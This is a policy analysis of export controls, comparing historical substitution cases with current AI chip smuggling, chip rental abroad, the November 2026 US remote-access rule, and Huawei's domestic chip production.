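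American satellite manufacturers lost a lot of business after 1999. Their trade association said their share of the world market fell from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). CSIS reports a fall from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The industry blamed the export controls, while the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

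The timing partly supports the State Department. An opinion piece in Via Satellite (2000) put the American share of new contracts at only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, two years before anyone marketed an ITAR-free satellite. Customers who left that early can't have been choosing such a satellite, although they may have wanted to avoid the delays that American manufacturers now faced. A few large contracts can also change the share a lot over seven months.

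The industry's estimates of lost sales allow a rough check. If the world market stayed near its 1999 level of almost $10 billion a year, the fall in American companies' share from 63 to 41 percent cost them about $2.2 billion a year, or about $15 billion from 1999 to 2005. The Space Review, an online journal, attributes losses of $2.5 billion to $6 billion in roughly that period mainly to ITAR. That would be a sixth to two-fifths of the total.

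SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law* reports a much larger estimate from the Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group, of $20.8 billion lost between 1999 and 2009. That is about $1.9 billion a year, so the association in effect blames the rules for almost the whole fall in market share. But the market also shrank. If it averaged only $5 billion a year, the fall in share cost American companies about $1.1 billion a year, well below the association's figure. The losses estimated by The Space Review would then account for between a third and four-fifths of that loss.

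The rules therefore probably cost American manufacturers billions of dollars, but these figures don't show whether they caused most of the decline. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. Even if Alcatel took that entire gain from American companies because of ITAR, the gain would account for only about half of what they lost.

### Chemicals for South Korean chipmakers

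On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need a separate licence for each contract to sell three chemicals to South Korea. Two of them are essential in chipmaking: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers, and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. The third, fluorinated polyimide, is used in screens. Japan cited poor South Korean export controls, while the press saw the move as retaliation for court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

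Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, used difference-in-differences and found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8 percent in the first three months of Japan's export controls. South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed, because more came from Taiwan and the United States. Japan had supplied only 32 percent of those imports in 2018, and China 63 percent.

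These shares understate how much the Japanese supply mattered. The trade figures combine ordinary hydrogen fluoride with the very pure kind that chipmakers need, and two Japanese companies divided the world market for the pure kind between them, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. The controls still allowed some exports. Japan delayed licences for the liquid form but granted the first one in November 2019.

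Makioka and Zhang found no clear fall in Japanese exports of the other two chemicals. The photoresist controls covered only the kind used with extreme-ultraviolet light to make the most advanced chips, and this kind made up less than 1 percent of the trade category by weight. South Korea had bought 88 percent of its photoresist from Japan in 2018, but it found another source for the restricted kind almost at once. The value of its photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold, mostly because of a higher price per kilogram, as we would expect if buyers had switched to the expensive advanced kind.

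The Belgian supplier was a joint venture with JSR, a Japanese company, so Samsung had changed the country it bought from but still relied on Japanese technology. This workaround worked within months because the supplier already knew how to make the product.

The effect on chip production is unclear. South Korean semiconductor exports fell late in 2019, but the world market for memory chips was weak then too. Imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands briefly dropped by 98.6 percent. Makioka and Zhang suggest that companies put off buying machines because they lacked the chemicals to run them. Companies could also have waited because the memory market was weak.

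South Korea subsidised domestic production, with mixed results. In February 2021 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that local production had progressed and Japanese suppliers had suffered, according to Kwon in the South Korean outlet Asia Economy. By the third anniversary of the controls, Nikkei called South Korean progress stagnant and said imports from Japan were rising again (Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*). When Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, South Korea still depended on it for about 70 percent of its photoresist, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

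### Which products were replaced quickly

| Product | Difficulty | What got through | Time to a substitute | Quality and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British yarn in France, from 1806 | Low: cheap machines, known designs | Smuggled yarn, at higher prices | Less than 10 years | Price still 25% above Britain's in the 1850s |
| Western computers in the Soviet Union, from 1949 | High: weak mass production | Licensed sales and smuggling | 8 years from IBM's original to the copy | Years out of date on release |
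| Intel processors in China, 2015 | High, but engineers had a head start | Existing Intel machines stayed in use | 14 months, after years of earlier work | World's fastest computer; cost to the state unclear |
| US satellite parts, from 1999 | Moderate: Europe already built satellites | Licensed exports | 3 years to reach the market | Good enough for large operators; cheaper launches |
| Japanese chemicals in South Korea, 2019 | High for the purest and most advanced kinds | Licensed exports from late 2019 | Months from other countries; home production unfinished in 2023 | Belgian photoresist matched the need; home production lagged |

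Companies found substitutes fastest when they already had a design and could get the tools to make it. French spinners could buy or build a jenny, and European satellite makers needed only to change some parts. Progress was slower when a country had to build a whole supply chain. Soviet engineers could design a computer like the BESM-6, but their factories couldn't make modern computers in large numbers. South Korean chipmakers quickly found photoresist in Belgium, while domestic producers were still trying to replace Japanese suppliers almost four years later. Chinese AI chips since 2022 are closer to the slower cases, because foreign governments also restrict the machines that make them.

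This pattern partly depends on hindsight. We call spinning machines easy to make because we know the French soon made many of them. A historian who knew only that French yarn cost twice as much as British yarn in 1806 might have called them hard to make. The times in the table also measure different things: three years for Alcatel to have a satellite to sell, less than ten for the French to build an industry, and eight for Soviet engineers to reach a design that was already old.

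The well-known cases probably make substitution look faster than it usually is. A ban that seems to produce the world's fastest computer makes the news, and an industry that loses sales to foreign rivals pays for studies of its losses. A country that does without a product, or uses a worse one, attracts less attention. CoCom is an exception, but it lasted 45 years and targeted a superpower.

A fairer test would follow every item on a control list, including those that nobody wrote about. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, an official US review from 1979, tabulates the number of items under CoCom's embargo and the exceptions its members approved. In the early years the list even included typewriters. Researchers could take a random sample of the listed items and check how many the Soviet Union learned to make, how long it took, and how many it never replaced.

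## Chips smuggled into China and chips rented abroad

Many Chinese AI companies already use the chips that the United States is trying to deny them, so they don't have to wait for domestic chipmakers to catch up with Nvidia. Smugglers have brought some of the chips into China. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere have rented out others, a practice that appeared to be lawful until November 2026. Smuggling is harder to measure than renting, and a policy that stops one may have no effect on the other.

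### How smuggling grew

Nobody has found public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the United States restricted the slightly weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for China. Gregory Allen of the policy institute CSIS told a House of Representatives committee in 2025 that, according to his industry sources, large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. He also cited journalists at The Information, who interviewed people in eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

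Public records show only a tiny part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months, for $1.7 million. C4ADS counted only chips mentioned in the available documents, and it thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

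Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips, so dealers can advertise them on social media. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said "There's no shortage," according to the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

The sales in that headline took place between April and July 2025. In April, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Chinese companies had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted the restriction in July, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered. This suggests that legal sales of a weaker chip can take customers away from smugglers, but we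 can't tell how many because there are no comparable sales figures for the months before April.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the compute in China and about 3 percent of the world's.

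A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from each end. For the supply end, it listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which together involve chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. It then reduced this number for allegations that are false or exaggerated and for chips that never reached China, and increased it for smuggling that nobody has detected:

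smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is true and arrived ÷ share of smuggling detected

In a rough version of the calculation, the assumed detection rate matters most. If three-quarters of the chips in the largest case and half of those in the second largest reached China, the twelve cases total about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's middle assumptions are that reports are 80 percent accurate and that investigators or journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25, which quadruples the total, gives about 610,000, not far from the 530,000 that Epoch AI gets from its full simulation of this end.

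With everything else unchanged, the estimate is 190,000 if the detection rate is 80 percent and 1.5 million if it is 10 percent. This nearly matches the range Epoch AI reports for the supply end, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent.

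For the other end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also thinks about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass the dealers, which raises the total to 144,000. Its simulation gives a higher total because a few very large dealers pull it up. For 2024 and 2025 together, the estimate from this end is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

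Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a number from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the supply-side estimate. This makes the bottom of the range look more certain than it is. Both estimates allow for totals well below 290,000, but the average is that low only if both draws are low or one is extremely low. If Epoch AI had pooled the draws instead of averaging them, the range would have started at roughly 200,000. Averaging also raised the middle of the estimate, as Epoch AI points out.

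If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay formula given earlier implies that losing a third of its compute would set China back by three months. Across Epoch AI's whole range, the smuggled share is about 20 to 57 percent, and the delay avoided by smuggling ranges from under two months to about six. This calculation ignores chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including them would lower the smuggled share of the companies' total compute.

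### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist made the first large estimate of chip smuggling into China for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). Listings that gave quantities averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and different dealers may also have advertised the same chips.

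They used a probabilistic model to allow for such problems. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their result as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, and their central estimate was about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that figure to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Smuggled into China | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
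|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | uses CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 | uses CNAS figure | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it thinks smugglers carried newer chips. It counts one B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as about two and a half H100s, and it estimates that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. This is why its estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from the previous year while the number of chips rose by two-thirds.

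The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers and some of its numbers from the same CNAS study. If dealers exaggerated their stock, all three estimates would be too high. The twelve cases are the main independent evidence.

### What the American cases have established

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, and no court has decided either of them.

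| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and its owner | At least $160 million of chips | Both pleaded guilty |
| Two other businessmen in the same investigation | Part of the same alleged network | Charged by December 2025 |
| Three people linked to Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of technology, including servers | Charged in March 2026 |
| Owner of a California technology company | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026; no plea a month later |
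| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Under investigation; blacklisted in November 2026 |

The guilty pleas came from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the US Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. Hao Global, a company in Texas, and its owner admitted smuggling H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI believes 1,776 of the smuggled chips reached China. It counts only those, which make up about 1 percent of the chips in its list.

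Super Micro is a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China through another company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers got there.

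Prosecutors say the man arrested in October sent his servers through Malaysia, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Infobae also describes thefts from warehouses and lorries in the United States. The logistics security company Overhaul counted more than $150 million of AI equipment lost in transit in 2026, but nobody knows how much of it was bound for China.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, including 136,000 chips. When Nvidia counted the chips at the company's sites, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap could have other causes, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them did. The Korea Times reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments are conducting a criminal investigation and that Singapore is looking into alleged false declarations about server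 purchases. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026, the US government put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on the Entity List, which cuts off nearly all of its chip supply but does not prove that it smuggled any chips.

If every missing Megaspeed chip turned out to be somewhere lawful, the alleged smuggling total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. The Super Micro indictment and the dealers in China would still be evidence of large-scale smuggling, because neither depends on Megaspeed.

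### Black-market prices

Buyers in China can get restricted chips but pay more for them than buyers elsewhere, so the controls have some effect but do not stop all evasion. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Its list includes two dealers for whom both prices are known. One sold hardware worth about $50 million for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent. The other sold hardware worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent.

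In two other cases on the list, H100s cost about $25,000 each before resale. Reselling them at 1.5 to 2 times that price gives smugglers $12,500 to $25,000 a chip to cover their costs and risks. A Chinese laboratory with a fixed budget that can buy only smuggled chips gets half to two-thirds as many as it would at the normal price. So even when there's "no shortage", as the distributor said, the controls reduce how much compute a given budget buys.

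A low premium doesn't prove that smuggling is easy, because Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad throughout this period, which probably kept the premium down. Two dealers are also too few to show whether the premium rose or fell over time.

### How renting works

A company in Beijing can use AI chips without bringing them into China by renting them from a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It sends its program and training data over the internet, the chips in Johor train the model, and the company downloads the finished weights. It can also leave the model there to answer users' questions.

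The data centre could buy its chips without a licence because neither Malaysia nor Singapore was a restricted destination. The headquarters test of 2023 kept Chinese-owned operators from doing the same, and BIS (2026) repeated in guidance on 31 May that chips for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence. But a Malaysian operator could buy chips in its own name and rent them to a Chinese customer, because under the older BIS guidance selling computing time didn't count as shipping the chips to the customer.

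Chinese companies made heavy use of this. They lease about 65 percent of Johor's data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That figure covers all capacity, so it doesn't show how many restricted chips they use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Nikkei Asia, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

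For rentals to rise from a quarter to a third of Chinese companies' total compute, they would have to grow by half, even if the compute inside China didn't grow at all in 2027. Companies would go from renting 33 units of compute for every 100 they have at home to renting 50. If they also added chips at home, rentals would have to grow by more than half.

Epoch AI's figure of one third covers only chips physically in China, so we can't simply add it to the quarter rented abroad. If both shares applied at the same time, then of every 100 units of compute that Chinese companies use, 25 would be rented abroad and 25 (a third of the remaining 75) would be smuggled. Half of their compute would come through these two routes. The real share at the end of 2026 is probably lower, because the smuggling figure is a year older and the US has since licensed large sales of the H200.

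Some of the best Chinese models may depend on these routes. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed sales of those chips to Chinese companies. DePue's claim comes from a social media post and doesn't settle whether the companies rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

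As long as renting chips abroad remains lawful, it is safer for a Chinese company than smuggling them, because the company doesn't have to pay dealers or risk losing a shipment. But a new US rule can end a lease in Johor within months, while a smuggled server in Shenzhen would keep running.

### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts renting and smuggling chips by separate means.

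The rule limits renting by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS measures computing power in "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. The limit is 12 million, and an H100 or H200 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. It takes 334 of the newer B200 chips, according to National Law Review.

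A Chinese company could still do useful research below this limit, but it couldn't train one of the largest models. The abandoned Diffusion Rule set its threshold for model weights at 10^26 calculations. Even at full speed, a training run of that size would take at least two years at the new limit with 8-bit numbers, and more than four with the 16-bit numbers that many developers use.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share work over a network, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing one customer's work among them. The rule also applies when the customer is a middleman. If a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, those chips count toward the limit, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

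The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later rents more than the limit to Chinese ones, it needs a licence for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could still let much of the business continue.

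A chip seller must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide that information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use.

To prevent smuggling, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. C4ADS traced some of the chips through India, which isn't one of the five. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

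There are two main exceptions. If the exporter reports the arrangement, Chinese companies can keep renting chips for systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, but not for systems that generate anything new. Companies with headquarters in the United States can bring chips into the five countries without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. But WilmerHale points out that American operators have no exemption from the limit on renting. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Johor without a licence but needs one to rent 758 of them to Alibaba.

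The text also leaves out data centres in the United States. National Law Review notes that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them there. This gap may matter less than it seems, since US authorities can investigate a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Johor.

It's uncertain how much of the rule will survive. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over cloud computing, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although it bears BIS's name. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule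 that was not written by BIS." The fellow took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end, according to Infobae. If so, officials who opposed the rule will now decide the licence applications.

China's commerce ministry said that it firmly opposed the rule and threatened to retaliate, Infobae reports, citing CNBC.

### Tracking chips and adding inspectors

One way to detect smuggled chips is to check each chip's location by timing its response to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China. The method can't locate a missing chip, but investigators could use it to decide which buyers to visit.

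Nvidia has built optional software for its customers that could indicate which country a chip is in. The company opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks and reports of diversion compulsory, according to Reuters. At the end of November 2026, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. Nvidia's supporters argue that a manufacturer can't keep watch over everything it has sold. That is a fair objection to making Nvidia liable for every diverted chip, but a weaker objection to requiring a check the company has already built.

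Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a chip in Johor rented to a company in Beijing is still where it is supposed to be. Customer checks can identify a Chinese customer, but they may miss chips that the operator has secretly resold unless someone also counts the chips still in the building. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs customer checks anyway, because without them it can't know how Chinese companies are using rented chips.

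Inspectors can count the chips, and they cost little compared with the chips' value. If each inspector costs $300,000 a year, an illustrative assumption, a hundred cost $30 million, little more than 1 percent of the value in the Super Micro case. Their effectiveness is harder to establish. Allen describes smugglers who got advance notice of an inspection and deceived the inspectors. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the site, yet a broker allegedly arranged to divert the chips. Unannounced and repeated visits should work better, but a US inspector needs the host government's permission to make them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country doesn't enforce American export controls, though he doesn't want companies to use it to get around them. Singaporean officials have inspected Megaspeed together with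 Americans.

Detecting more smuggling may not deter much by itself. In the earlier invented example, smuggling became unprofitable once the authorities caught one shipment in six. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists have detected about one smuggled chip in four, yet smuggling roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. Detection often came long after the chips had arrived and the smugglers had their money. Checks that stop a shipment, or at least reveal it within weeks, should therefore deter more than an indictment a year later.

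The most serious objection to all these measures is that smugglers will switch to other routes. They already have several, and officials who guarded the railways against Chinese migrants in the 1880s and 1890s found that people switched to boats and mountain trails. But switching takes effort or money, and not everyone does it. If the authorities close a route that carried 60 units and 20 of those units go by other routes instead, smuggling still falls by 40 units.

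How much would move depends on whether a few large schemes or many small ones carry most of the chips, and the evidence doesn't show which. Epoch AI's list suggests that two large schemes carried most of them. If so, breaking those up would leave a gap that small dealers would struggle to fill. But large schemes are easier to notice, so the list may overstate their share. Hundreds of small schemes could be carrying most of the trade, and they would be much harder to stop. Epoch AI says the recent disruption of several major operations may reduce the flow, but its estimate ends in December 2025, before prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges.

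## Chinese-made chips as a replacement

If China could make enough AI chips of its own, breaking up smuggling networks would do little to slow it down. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. But those chips will provide only about as much compute as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4 percent of the compute that Nvidia will ship that year. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and a memory shortage limits how many Huawei can finish.

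### Design

Design is probably the smallest obstacle to China replacing foreign AI chips with its own. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and similar memory speed. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on paper. The gap per dollar is smaller, at 3.4 times, if a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes. However, Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. If that increase comes on top of the assumed price, the gap per dollar is 5.4 times.

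Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip lead over Huawei to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, but this seems to assume that Huawei will still be selling the 950. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei now plans to launch the 950's successor, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, months ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is about nine times as fast as the 960.

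Oddly, the 950 is weaker on paper than the 910C, the chip it replaces. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, takes this as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling. Epoch AI's explanation is similar but more specific. The 910C has two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) of about 665 square millimetres each, and Huawei shrank them to about 400 in the 950. A large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is

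yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a process that gets 70 percent of dies right at 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone chip, gets only 12 percent right at 800. With the same defect rate, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's. A silicon wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would yield over three times as many working ones. The 70 percent is an assumption, but it shows why a company with an unreliable factory might choose a weaker chip.

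### Fabrication

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's chips without the best lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead until 2030.

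CSIS mentions reports that former ASML engineers have built an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. A working prototype is far from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a month, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made extreme-ultraviolet machines to matter until after 2030.

SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei, even if they aren't very good. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and says 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month.

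But Huawei's past output is a poor guide to how much SMIC can produce, because TSMC made many of the dies. McGuire says TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. At two dies per chip, that would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. So some of the apparent success of Chinese chipmaking came from evading the controls.

### Memory

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor so that data can move between them very quickly. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's production this year depends on these sources:

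| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese-made HBM, and even that figure may be too high. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. Only 20 to 30 percent of the latest HBM from CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, works, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK hynix. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

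The two sources also disagree about the 950PR's memory. Tom's Hardware says a card Huawei built around the chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI infers that the chip uses a slower type of memory, partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but hasn't said who makes it. If the 950PR does use HBM, China has a larger HBM supply than Epoch AI thinks.

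A chip with slow memory is still useful for part of running a model. The model first reads the user's request all at once, which depends mostly on computing speed. It then writes the answer piece by piece, reading its weights from memory again for each piece. If it reads 100 gigabytes each time, a 950PR, whose memory supplies 1.6 terabytes a second, can write at most 16 pieces a second for one user, while a 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second, can write at most 40. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for reading requests and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

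Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied it with in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Under very optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia might produce in 2028.

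The Chinese memory maker CXMT can afford new factories, but it still has to learn how to make HBM reliably. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier.

### Software

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, although the two chips' specifications are much closer. The figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents is also based on specifications, so it probably overstates the performance Huawei's customers get.

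Software matters less for running a finished model than for training a new one. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest network links 72. But every chip in Nvidia's network can communicate with every other at full speed, whereas in Huawei's system the speed depends on how far apart two chips are. The software has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the software does this.

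CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, should improve as more people use it. Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips find faults in it, and Huawei can fix them and use what it learns to design its next chip. Nvidia's software improved in the same way, with help from American laboratories. A ban on Nvidia chips speeds this up by moving more work to Ascend.

### Comparing output and total compute

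Early estimates of Huawei's output were much too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire assumed 800,000 for Huawei, a deliberately extreme figure that was double the highest public estimate he knew of for finished chips. The research company IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

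McGuire's conclusion still held despite this, because he had calculated the result under the extreme assumption too. In that case, Huawei would produce 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is about what Epoch AI now estimates.

Nvidia sells to the whole world, though, so even 4 percent of its output is large relative to China's total compute. ChinaTalk estimates that total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, including legally imported, smuggled, rented and domestic chips. Huawei's output in 2026 would add almost a third to the central estimate.

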